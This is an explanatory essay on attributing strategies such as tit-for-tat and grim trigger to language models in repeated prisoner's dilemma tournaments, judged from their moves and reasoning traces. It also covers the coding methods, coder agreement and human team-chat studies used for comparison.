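# Attributing strategies to language models from their reasoning traces in repeated games

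## Repeated games, strategies and reasoning traces

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. With the standard payoffs, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 point each. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3 if the other player cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other player defects). Two players who care only about their own score therefore both defect and earn 1 point each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

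Playing many times against the same partner gives each player a reason to cooperate, because the partner can punish a defection later. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play a repeated game of this kind against one another, and a simple program, tit-for-tat, outscored far more elaborate ones. Researchers now run similar contests with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody wrote a language model's rule of play, so researchers can't look it up. They can instead examine its moves and, often, a passage of text it produces before each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected almost 32,000 such passages from models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

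People who read these passages, or reasoning traces, tend to conclude that a model plays tit-for-tat, forgives, or holds a grudge. There is disagreement about what would justify such a conclusion. Some hold that the trace is sufficient evidence. Others hold that only the moves count as evidence, and only over many games. A third view is that the trace counts as evidence once an experiment has shown that it affects the move.

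### How an episode ends

A round is one simultaneous choice by both players. An episode is one complete repeated game, and players remember nothing from earlier episodes. Experimenters end episodes in one of two ways, and a sensible player acts differently depending on which one they use.

When players know the number of rounds in advance, defecting is best in the last round because nobody can punish it afterwards. If both players will defect in the last round anyway, cooperating in the round before brings no later benefit, so defecting is best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, all models from 2024 and 2025. When the prompt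 said the game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five models cooperated in every round of every game, while GPT-5 defected only in round ten. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout, so GPT-5's late defections look like a response to the announced ending rather than to its partners' behavior.

The other way is to end the episode after each round with a fixed probability *w*. An episode then lasts 1/*w* rounds on average, and no round is ever certain to be the last. Whether cooperation pays depends on *w*. Take a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating with that partner throughout earns 3/*w* points on average. Defecting from now on earns 5 points once, and then 1 point in each of the (1 − *w*)/*w* further rounds to be expected. Cooperation does at least as well when

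3/*w* ≥ 5 + (1 − *w*)/*w*, which simplifies to *w* ≤ 1/2.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of the game ending after each round. By this sum, cooperating with such a partner earns 30 points versus 14 for defecting at 10 percent, 12 versus 8 at 25 percent, and 4 versus about 5.3 at 75 percent. Their episodes also stopped at 30 rounds, which slightly lowers both 10 percent figures. A model that defects in the 75 percent tournament may have calculated that defection earns more, whatever its attitude to reciprocity.

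### Strategies as rules over histories

A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of each move, for every possible history of the game. An episode follows only one history, but the strategy also covers all the histories that did not occur.

The strategies that matter most here depend on at most the previous round. Pal and colleagues write each strategy as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the partner defected.

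| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | 1 | *g* | 1 | *g* |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

TFT cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. GTFT does the same, except that it cooperates after a defection with probability *g*, which Payne and Alloui-Cros set at 10 percent. GRIM is the unforgiving partner from the sum above. Its row needs only one round of memory because a GRIM player who has just defected must already have met a defection. WSLS repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points, which counts as a win, and switches if it earned 1 or 0, which counts as a loss. All four are forms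 of reciprocal play, in which cooperation depends on whether the partner has cooperated. ALLC and ALLD ignore the partner's moves.

### Two senses of "forgiving"

Writers on these games use "forgiving" in two senses. Payne and Alloui-Cros call TFT forgiving because it cooperates again as soon as the opponent does. A few lines later they use the same word for GTFT's occasional cooperation straight after a defection, before the opponent has cooperated again.

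The GTFT behaviour is immediate forgiveness, or cooperating in the round right after the partner defected (the CD and DD columns of the table). The TFT behaviour is resumption, or returning to cooperation after the partner has returned to it (the DC column). TFT always resumes and never forgives immediately, GTFT always resumes and sometimes forgives immediately, and GRIM does neither. WSLS defects after the partner's first defection. It then keeps defecting if the partner cooperates, but cooperates if the partner defects again.

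"Claude is forgiving" could describe quite different moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Anthropic's entrant, Claude 3 Haiku, as the most forgiving reciprocator, willing to restore cooperation "even after being exploited or successfully defecting". Cooperating after being exploited is immediate forgiveness. Cooperating after its own successful defection is resumption only if that defection was a punishment; if the defection was unprovoked, it is closer to an apology. A count based only on the previous round counts resumptions and apologies together.

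### Four kinds of text that researchers call reasoning

Some experimenters ask for a rationale before the move. Payne and Alloui-Cros prompted models with the rules, the payoffs, the chance of the game ending and the moves so far, then asked for reasoning followed by a single letter, C or D. The model has the rationale in its context when it generates the letter, so the rationale can influence the move, but it may not.

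Many recent models also have a built-in reasoning phase, in which they write a long working text before the visible reply, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Companies that sell access to these models mostly withhold this text and provide a summary, which is a third kind of text. The fourth kind is an explanation the model gives after the move, when the experimenter shows it what it chose and asks why. This explanation cannot have influenced the move it explains, but it can influence the next one if it stays in the conversation.

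These kinds of text are easy to confuse, even within one experiment. Pal and colleagues ended their main prompt with an instruction to give only the chosen letter and no explanation. This removed the rationale but not Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning phase, which Google offers no way to switch off. Payne and Alloui-Cros used Gemini 2.5 Flash in their tournaments, and the model probably wrote each published rationale after a separate reasoning phase. According to Google's documentation, it reasons by default, and Payne and Alloui-Cros report leaving nearly all settings at their defaults.

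Researchers can currently see only a summary of the reasoning from the best-known commercial models. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes no setting that returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models return an empty field unless the request asks for the summary. Several of those models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the reply itself, so experimenters who want a rationale before the move have to word the request carefully. OpenAI and Google also withhold the raw text and supply a summary only on request. The phrase "tit-for-tat" in such a summary may be the summariser's label for a longer passage that never used it.

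Some other models expose their raw reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents an interface that returns the model's chain of thought with its answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the company's open-weight models, which also expose the raw text. For older studies, the exact model version matters. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary and customers had to contact their account team for the full text. Two papers from 2025 that quote "Claude's reasoning" may therefore be quoting different kinds of text.

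When an episode runs as one long conversation, the model may be able to read its own reasoning from earlier rounds. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 on carry reasoning forward from earlier turns by default, and earlier ones do not. Anthropic keeps it for most recent models and strips it for older ones. DeepSeek drops it unless the model has called an external tool. If the reasoning carries over, a model that wrote "tit-for-tat" in round 2 can read those words in round 3 and repeat them, so ten traces that all name the same strategy are much weaker evidence than ten independent traces would be. Payne and Alloui-Cros avoided this by giving the model no memory except the record of moves against the current opponent, so it had to work out its account afresh each time.

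### A six-round example

The following transcript is invented. It is about the simplest case in which someone might say that a model plays tit-for-tat.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Model | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Model's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The opponent defected once, in round 3. The model did not forgive immediately. In its trace for round 4, it wrote that it was "using tit-for-tat", and then it defected. It resumed cooperating once, in round 5, after the opponent had done so. Both players finished on 17 points.

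### Fit, prediction and cause

"The model plays tit-for-tat" can mean at least three things about this transcript, and they need increasingly strong evidence.

The weakest claim is that the moves fit the rule, and they do, since TFT plays exactly C C C D C C against this opponent. Most of the other rules in the table don't fit. ALLD fails in round 1 and ALLC in round 4, and both GRIM and WSLS would have defected again in round 5. GTFT could also have produced these moves, since it would have defected in round 4 nine times in ten.

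A stronger claim is that the rule predicts the model's moves in histories not yet seen. The players never both defected in the same round of these six, so the transcript doesn't show what the model does after DD. TFT defects there. But Pal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, in their first experiment, defected whenever the partner had just exploited it and cooperated after every other outcome, including mutual defection. They call this strategy Forgiver, and it would have produced the same six moves as TFT.

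Their method tests the prediction claim directly. They argue that earlier studies mostly recorded the outcomes of particular games, which doesn't establish the underlying strategy. They instead described each possible outcome of the previous round to the model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome and another 50 times for the opening round. GPT-4o's answers matched the GRIM row of the table exactly. Using hypothetical histories is less of a weakness here than it would be with human players, because a model with no memory between calls receives any history only as text in its prompt. The more serious limit is that these prompts described only one previous round, so the resulting probabilities can miss the effect of earlier rounds. When the prompt described the last two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before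 that, although its five probabilities from the first experiment implied that it would always cooperate after mutual cooperation.

The strongest claim is the causal one, that the model makes its moves because it follows the rule. This can be false even when the rule predicts every move. A model might choose each move by weighing up points, happen to match TFT, and then write "tit-for-tat" because that is the familiar name for such play. If the causal claim is true, a model that had settled on GRIM in round 4 would have defected in round 5. Payne and Alloui-Cros make a claim this strong when they conclude that the models' reasoning is "integral to their decision". They argue partly that random endings and unfamiliar opponents leave a model little to recall from its training data. That is evidence against rote recall, but it doesn't show that a particular written rationale led to the move that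 followed.

### Whose strategy the trace describes

Traces often discuss the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros print one from the fourth move of a game between Gemini and a GTFT program. Gemini wrote that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, cited the 25 percent chance that the game ends, and chose to defect, partly because the opponent "seems likely to defect as well". That expresses a belief about the opponent's strategy without giving a rule for Gemini's own play.

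It is also a poor belief. GTFT opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection. If Gemini's count is right, the program defected twice, in rounds 2 and 3, in reply to Gemini's defections in rounds 1 and 2. A coder (a person or model that sorts traces into categories) who labeled this trace "retaliates against defectors" would reverse the order of events.

A player's own strategy can differ completely from the one it believes its opponent is using. One of the scripted programs in the same tournaments, called Bayesian, keeps a running probability that its opponent is playing TFT, GRIM, ALLC or ALLD, and makes the best reply to whichever seems most likely. If it wrote traces, the strategies named in them would be its opponent's possible strategies, not its own. In the six-round example, the phrase "using tit-for-tat" refers to the model. It would be false of the opponent, which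 defected in round 3 right after the model had cooperated, something TFT never does.

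## The view that the trace shows the strategy

A move is one letter, while the trace behind it can run to several hundred words. Payne and Alloui-Cros print a trace from a game that had a 25 percent chance of ending after each round. Gemini was facing a WSLS program, both players had cooperated for six rounds, and Gemini cooperated again. The move alone is little evidence of Gemini's strategy, because ALLC, TFT, GTFT, GRIM and WSLS all cooperate at that point. In the trace, however, Gemini guessed that its opponent was either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocator such as TFT. It worked out that defecting would earn 5 points at once but would probably bring retaliation in the next round. It also correctly calculated that the game would last four more rounds on average (1/0.25).

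Passages like this are the best argument for reading strategies from traces. The moves of one episode reveal only a small part of a strategy. A player can write down what it would do if the opponent defected, what kind of opponent it thinks it has, and how long it expects the game to last. An observer with only the moves would have to wait for a defection, and would then learn only how the player responds in that case. The text also exposes mistaken beliefs. Gemini was wrong about the kind of opponent it had, which seven rounds of cooperation could not have revealed. Its forecast for the next round was still right, since WSLS does defect after someone exploits it.

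### Team chats in human experiments

Economists had the same idea before language models could play these games. If two people play as a team and have to agree on each move, their messages record their reasoning. Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, used such dialogues from games with a known last round. Teams cooperated because it paid more and because they expected their opponents to see this too, while fully expecting defection near the end, which their early moves could not have shown. Cooper and Kagel (2019), in the talk slides *Infinitely Repeated PD Games*, called team dialogues a "poor man's" fMRI, and arguably better than a real one.

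The closest human parallel to the language-model studies is Cooper and Kagel's *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2022). In it, 58 two-person teams of students played a series of episodes, each with a 10 percent chance of ending after every round. Teammates typed messages that the opposing team couldn't see. A move took effect once both teammates had entered the same choice and left it unchanged for five seconds.

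The chats made it possible to distinguish teams whose moves looked alike. Many teams began by always defecting, mostly because they didn't trust the other side, and later tried cooperating before the opponent did. Coders found that 53 percent of the teams that made this change hoped the opponent would follow their example, while another 24 percent were testing whether the opponent was willing to cooperate at all. In the record of moves, both groups appear to cooperate once or twice against a defector.

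The chats also explained some defections that would otherwise look unprovoked. The game had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, however long it had lasted, but a few teams cooperated until about round ten and then defected because they thought the game was "due" to end. One team settled on round nine because that was about the average length. The coders called this strategy Grim with Counting and found it in about 6 percent of episodes.

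Cooper and Kagel then compared the coded strategies with those they inferred from the same teams' moves using strategy frequency estimation (SFEM). This statistical method finds the mixture of candidate strategies that makes the observed moves most probable. The GRIM variants include lenient versions that tolerate two or three defections, and the TFT variants include versions that open with a defection.

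| Strategy | Chats, episodes 1–3 | Moves, episodes 1–3 | Chats, episodes 5–7 | Moves, episodes 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 52% | 44% | 32% | 19% |
| GRIM and variants | 31% | 3% | 51% | 38% |
| TFT and variants | 16% | 54% | 16% | 42% |

The two methods disagree badly about TFT. The chats suggest this is because teams rarely planned how to restore cooperation after it broke down, which is the only situation where TFT can be seen in the moves. Teams had a simple plan for the first few rounds, such as cooperating a few times and giving up if the other team kept defecting, and improvised when something else happened. An improvised return to cooperation looks like TFT in the moves, so SFEM cannot distinguish it from a planned one.

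This is good evidence that text can correct an interpretation of the moves. It also shows a problem with inferring a full strategy from a trace, because these teams mostly didn't have one. Many of the chats contained only the beginning of a rule.

The coders based their labels on the teams' moves as well as the text, and a team kept its label in later episodes as long as its moves still fitted. One team first used a lenient version of GRIM in its eighth episode and never discussed strategy again, but coders gave it the same label for the next four episodes because its play matched perfectly. Teams discussed their choices in 15 percent of rounds, and 21 percent of those discussions touched on strategy, so teams talked about strategy in roughly 3 percent of rounds. Because the coders saw the moves, it is unsurprising that all 183 episodes coded as ALLD began with a defection.

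The comparison with SFEM also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft, *Infinitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2019), described the strategies in the chats as similar in aggregate to the statistical estimates. All six team sessions took place in 2016 and 2017, before that draft, so the later disagreement must come from a change in the analysis. I would therefore trust the direction of the gap in the table more than its size.

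Talking also changed how people played. Teams switched between outcomes less often than individuals, 0.85 times per episode against 1.43. In a further treatment, one person made all the decisions for a silent partner who shared the payoff, and these pairs played much like individuals. Having a partner therefore made little difference by itself, and the steadier play came from discussing the decisions and making them together. A model that has to write a rationale before each move may also play differently from the same model asked only for the letter of its move.

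A team's chat is better evidence than a model's rationale in one respect. Teammates had to persuade each other through the chat. When a team discussed only a change from its last outcome, it made the change 54 percent of the time. When it discussed both switching to cooperation and staying with defection, it switched 13 percent of the time. A language model has nobody to convince, so its text, unlike a team's chat, could have no effect on its choice.

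The intended reader can also affect what a text reveals about strategy. Kagel (2018), in *Cooperation through communication*, studied messages between opponents rather than teammates, and found that they dwelt on the gains from cooperation and hardly mentioned punishment. A player may well intend to punish a defector but leave that out of a friendly message, so the omission is only weak evidence that the player has no such plan.

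Experimenters can also avoid having to infer a strategy by asking players to specify one. In *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies*, Cason and Mui (2018) had individuals and groups choose from a long list of strategies for a noisy game, in which chance sometimes reversed an intended move. They also coded the groups' chats, but didn't need them to identify each group's strategy. According to Cooper and Kagel, groups that worried about the noise tended to choose lenient strategies. However, a menu nudges players towards complete rules they might never have formed by themselves.

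### How coders turn traces into data

Nobody can read 32,000 rationales with equal care, so researchers sort them into categories. They first have to decide how much text each code should cover. Coding each round's trace separately can miss a plan made earlier. Cooper and Kagel found that teams often developed a plan over several rounds and acted on it later without repeating it, so they had one pair of coders go through the chats round by round and another pair assign one strategy to each episode.

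The easiest way to code traces is to count keywords. A script searches each trace for "tit-for-tat", "retaliate" or "chance of ending" and records whether each phrase occurs. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. But the count doesn't show whose strategy a phrase describes. Gemini's rationale against the WSLS program contains "Tit-for-Tat" twice, both times as a guess about the opponent. The script would also count a trace in which the model considered tit-for-tat and rejected it.

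A coder with a list of categories can deal with such cases. Increasingly, that coder is another language model, called a model judge. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used one to analyze traces from prisoner's dilemmas and other games in which they told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0 to 100 percent. They defined 17 possible justifications in advance, and their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, marked each one it found in a trace.

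Maximizing one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model in every scenario. "Superrationality", roughly the idea that a similar partner will probably make the same choice, appeared in steadily more traces as the similarity score rose, with a peak of 96 percent. Concern for the two players' joint payoff was mostly absent. Kundu and colleagues concluded that the models cooperated largely because they took cooperation to be the best choice for themselves.

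A checklist of this kind gives much more detail than a keyword count, but it records only which reasons are present, not how much each one mattered. A trace that mentions superrationality in passing gets the same mark as one that relies on it entirely. A reason also does not identify a strategy, because "maximizes its own payoff" is compatible with TFT, GRIM and ALLD, depending on what the model believes about its opponent.

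The method that demands the most of coders is to give each trace or episode a strategy label directly. Researchers can then compare the label with the moves. In the six-round example, a coder would assign the label TFT because the model wrote "using tit-for-tat" before the defection in round 4. If the model had written only "they defected, so I will defect", the text would fit TFT, GRIM and several other rules, and a careful coder would not assign a strategy. Cooper and Kagel allowed their coders to leave an episode uncoded for this reason.

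The list of available labels also affects the result. Two of the categories in the team-chat study, including Grim with Counting, came from the coders, not the researchers. When Cooper and Kagel asked two groups of undergraduates to draw up their own lists, both groups put ordinary GRIM, its lenient versions and Grim with Counting under one heading, so a coder using either list would have missed the gambler's fallacy.

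### The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros

Payne and Alloui-Cros applied the category method to language models on a large scale. They ran seven tournaments, using small models that are now well behind the best available. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, one with a 10 percent chance of the game ending after each round and the other with a 25 percent chance. Four used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of these had ending chances of 10, 25 and 75 percent, and in the fourth, also at 10 percent, they kept putting a randomly playing program back into the population. The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku.

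In the first six tournaments, the models played against ten scripted programs. Each of these began with two copies of every player, 24 in all, and every pair played one match, for a total of 276. Players with above-average scores then gained copies while the others lost them, and the process ran for five phases. The last tournament had 20 players, with four copies each of the three models, the Bayesian program and the random program. It produced 12,355 of the 31,949 moves and rationales.

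To describe how each model played, Payne and Alloui-Cros computed how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They call these four conditional cooperation rates a strategic fingerprint. As before, the player's own move comes first in the label for each outcome.

| Model and tournament | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
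| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | none | none |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% with random program | 0.993 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% with random program | 0.991 | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.065 |
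| GPT-4o mini, last tournament | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, last tournament | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, last tournament | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |

Outside the 75 percent tournament, all the models almost always continued mutual cooperation, but they behaved differently after a defection. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 percent of the time right after being exploited, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini in the same tournament. Gemini's rates at 10 and 25 percent are closer to the GRIM row of the earlier table than to the TFT row, because TFT always cooperates after DC and Gemini did so at most a fifth of the time.

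At 75 percent, Gemini cooperated in 2.2 percent of rounds, all of them opening rounds, because its cooperation rate after every outcome was zero. It grew from 2 copies to 16, and the other 8 survivors were all a version of TFT that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, cooperated 96 percent of the time and had died out by the third phase. Its cooperation rate after CD was 0.167, or one in six, and Payne and Alloui-Cros report that it retaliated five times after being exploited. Each time, the game ended before it could choose again. TFT and GRIM would have retaliated in the same way, but ALLC never would, so these figures don't support their description of GPT-4o mini's strategy as "pure, unconditional cooperation".

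Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random 10 percent sample of the traces, about 3,195 rationales, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku code it. The models coded whether each rationale referred to the time horizon explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent's type. Both models had also been players.

Neither question is about what strategy the model was following. When the paper calls Gemini ruthless or Claude forgiving, it is mainly describing the fingerprints, which come from the moves. The coded traces show how often the models wrote about time and about their opponents, which may help to explain a strategy but doesn't identify one.

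Both kinds of reference were common. Counting only codes on which the two coders agreed, the paper reports that 95 percent of Gemini's rationales referred to the horizon and 77 percent modeled the opponent, compared with 76 and 75 percent for OpenAI's models. The horizon figures are doubtful, however, because the paper's breakdown by tournament, with the same restriction, gives much lower ones. It has 1,175 mentions in 1,678 Gemini rationales (70 percent) and 558 in 970 OpenAI rationales (58 percent), though Gemini's share is still higher.

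Counting mentions of the horizon also groups together rationales that use it in opposite ways. Two of Claude's printed rationales, both counted as horizon awareness, come from games against the random program with a 10 percent chance of ending. In one, Claude called this a "high probability" of ending, wrote that it would consider only the immediate payoff, and defected. In the other, it cited the same 10 percent, wrote about a longer relationship, and cooperated.

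### Agreement between coders

If two coders agree on 87 percent of rationales, that sounds reliable. But when one answer is very common, coders will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *A* be the observed share of agreement and *E* the share expected if each coder gave its answers at its own overall rate but without looking at the text. Then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

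Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The opponent codes in Payne and Alloui-Cros make a good example. The Gemini coder answered "yes" for 73.0 percent of rationales and the Claude coder for 85.5 percent. By chance, both would say "yes" in 0.730 × 0.855 = 62.4 percent of cases and both "no" in 0.270 × 0.145 = 3.9 percent, so *E* is 66.3 percent. They actually agreed on 86.6 percent, which gives

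κ = (0.866 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) ≈ 0.60.

The coders therefore achieved about 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. On the horizon question, they agreed less often, 84.0 percent of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.75, because they used the three answers more evenly and chance agreement was only about 35 percent.

These two values, 0.75 and 0.60, appear in the paper's appendix. The methods section gives a single kappa of 0.79 and calls it substantial agreement, which matches neither of them and overstates both. (The human coders in the team-chat study also reached 0.79, on a harder task with more categories, before they met to settle their differences.)

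The published rates imply that the coders agreed on "yes" for about 72.5 percent of rationales and on "no" for 14 percent. The Claude coder alone marked 13 percent "yes", and the Gemini coder alone about half a percent. Nearly all the disagreement runs in one direction, so carelessness doesn't explain it. Payne and Alloui-Cros checked a sample of the disputed cases and found that the two models had applied different definitions. Gemini counted only an explicit hypothesis, such as "they seem to be a TitForTat player", while Claude counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as "since they have cooperated, I will".

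Claude's definition counts a player as modeling its opponent if it copies the opponent's last move and mentions doing so. That may be reasonable for some purposes, but it makes "opponent modeling" nearly the same as "gives a reciprocal reason". High agreement wouldn't have settled which definition was better, because two coders who both used Claude's would have had an excellent kappa without distinguishing the two concepts.

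### Is the rationale part of the decision?

Payne and Alloui-Cros firmly hold that the rationales are integral to the decision rather than "spandrels", by-products with no function. Their most general argument is that a language model does not think and write in separate stages. It produces the rationale and the letter in one stretch of text, and the rationale constrains the letter that follows.

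This shows that the rationale can influence the move, but not how much it does so in a given case, because the model can also draw on the payoffs, the history and the chance of the game ending, which are all in the prompt. The model may have been going to play D from the start and written a rationale that leads to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also probably had a hidden reasoning phase before it wrote the published rationale, so its reasoning may have taken place there instead.

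Their other arguments are about correlations. Gemini wrote about the horizon almost without exception in the 75 percent tournament and almost never cooperated there, which seems to show the reasoning at work. But the prompt told Gemini the chance of ending. That number could have produced both the sentence about the horizon and the defection, even if the sentence had no effect on the move. Comparing tournaments can't separate these possibilities. Comparing rationales within one condition is better, since the number stays the same. The paper gives the figures for Gemini (sample sizes in brackets):

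| Chance of ending | Cooperation when the rationale mentions the horizon | Cooperation when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.2% (696) | 85.3% (381) |
| 25% | 62.5% (120) | 81.6% (98) |
| 75% | 0.7% (146) | 0.0% (2) |
| 10% with random program | 93.4% (213) | 13.6% (22) |

In the largest comparison, mentioning the horizon made no detectable difference. The gap of 1.9 points has a margin of error of more than 4 points, and the true margin is wider because rounds from the same episode aren't independent. At 75 percent, only two rationales failed to mention the horizon, which is too few for a comparison.

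The other two rows do show large gaps, in opposite directions. A defender of the trace view could fairly reply that thinking about a long game favors cooperation and thinking about a shorter one favors defection, but both gaps have simpler explanations. The 25 percent row contains 218 rationales, more than a tenth of the moves in either 25 percent tournament, so it must pool the older and newer Gemini, which cooperated 47 and 77 percent of the time. If the older model mentioned the horizon more often, the gap could appear even if mentioning it had no effect on cooperation. In the tournament with the random program, the 22 rationales without a mention may come largely from games that had already collapsed into mutual defection, where the opponent's record was the obvious thing to write about. It is also unclear why attention to a 25 percent chance of ending should lower cooperation, since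 cooperating with a GRIM partner still scores higher than defecting at that rate.

The evidence on opponent modeling looks stronger at first. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76.2 percent of the time (96 of 126) if their rationale modeled the opponent, and never (0 of 23) if it didn't. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6 percent (196 of 203) and 84.9 percent (73 of 86). The counts are calculated from the published sample sizes. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the OpenAI result compelling evidence that modeling minds matters to the models' strategic thought.

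The zero is much weaker evidence given how the coders worked. A rationale for retaliation will nearly always mention the defection it answers, and Claude would code such a rationale "yes" even if it contained no theory of the opponent. The rationale would then count as modeling if Gemini agreed and drop out if Gemini disagreed, assuming that the paper used only agreed codes here, as it did in the neighboring comparisons. It would be very unlikely to end up among the rationales without modeling. Those would mostly be texts that ignore the opponent's last move, and a model that ignores a defection would not be expected to retaliate. So the coding rule by itself creates much of the link between modeling and retaliation.

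Payne and Alloui-Cros also find that Gemini modeled its opponent in only 44 of 147 coded rationales from the 75 percent tournament. They take this as strategic thinking, since an opponent's character matters less in a short game. But games there lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three moves in four were opening moves. An opening move has no history from which to form a hypothesis about the opponent, so opening moves alone would produce about as many rationales without modeling as they found (70 percent).

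Both models also wrote less about the opponent's type after a defection than after cooperation. Gemini's rate fell from 78.5 to 70.2 percent and OpenAI's from 87.1 to 84.6. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a system that only generated after-the-fact justifications would have no reason to change its style like this. I don't find that persuasive, because a response to a defection is easy to justify. "They defected, so I will" needs no theory of the opponent, so a system that only wrote justifications might well write shorter ones in that case.

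Their best evidence comes from mistakes in the models' reasoning. In the fifth round of one game, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had "consistently cooperated" and chose to cooperate, but its opponent, the random program, had defected in the previous round. They argue that the model would more likely have defected if it had decided from the real record and made up a reason afterwards. They make a similar argument from a rationale in which Gemini miscalculated the expected length of the game. These cases are better evidence than the correlations because the errors aren't in the prompt, so the prompt can't directly account for them.

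Two other explanations are still possible. The model may have misread the history before it wrote anything, and the misreading may then have shaped both the text and the move. Or the move may have had nothing to do with the error. GPT-4o mini cooperated 18.5 percent of the time after being exploited in its 25 percent tournament, presumably with the record read correctly in most cases, so a single cooperation after a defection is not very unusual. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to add the error to the text or remove it, and see whether the move changes.

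### Coding practice and coder error

Some of these problems are avoidable. The disagreement over opponent modeling came from a missing definition, which a written codebook would have supplied. For each category, a codebook gives a rule, a clear example and a borderline case with a decision. Cooper and Kagel gave their coders this kind of guidance. Under "myopia", they listed three signs and told the coders not to distinguish between them. They also let the coders propose new categories and did not tell them the hypotheses. For strategies in repeated games, a codebook should at least separate the player's own rule from its guess about the opponent's rule, and immediate forgiveness from resumption.

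Coders should not see the move if the aim is to test whether the trace predicts it. The coders in the team-chat study did see the moves, which helped them find the most likely strategy but means their labels can't serve as an independent test. With language models, hiding the letter that stands for the move isn't enough. Most rationales end with the move, so the last sentence or two must also be removed. Coders also shouldn't know which model wrote the trace, because expecting Gemini to be ruthless, for example, could bias their labels. This may be hard to hide from a model judge if it recognizes the style of its own model family.

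People should check a sample of the codes by hand. Payne and Alloui-Cros's file list describes a "hand-coded" sample of more than 5,000 rationales, but their methods and results sections describe only coding by the two models. Hand-checking also catches slips in the researchers' own reading. The paper presents one OpenAI rationale from the 75 percent tournament as a decision to defect, but the quoted text ends with "I will continue to cooperate" and a reason for doing so. This is probably a slip, since the paper reports elsewhere that OpenAI's coded moves in that tournament were all cooperative. If the recorded move really was defection, the case would be far more interesting, because the trace would contradict the move.

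A hand-checked sample also makes it possible to correct the estimated rates. Suppose a judge finds a TFT plan in 40 percent of traces. People then read 200 of those traces. Fifty really contain such a plan and the judge found 45 of them, so its sensitivity is 0.9. The other 150 don't, and the judge correctly passed over 120, so its specificity is 0.8. If the true rate is *t*, the judge should report

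0.9*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*).

Setting this equal to 0.40 gives *t* = 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percent. In general,

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The corrected figure is still uncertain, partly because 150 traces give only a rough estimate of the specificity. In this example, that alone adds an uncertainty of 6 or 7 points either way. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the judge is barely better than guessing, and the correction can't make up for that.

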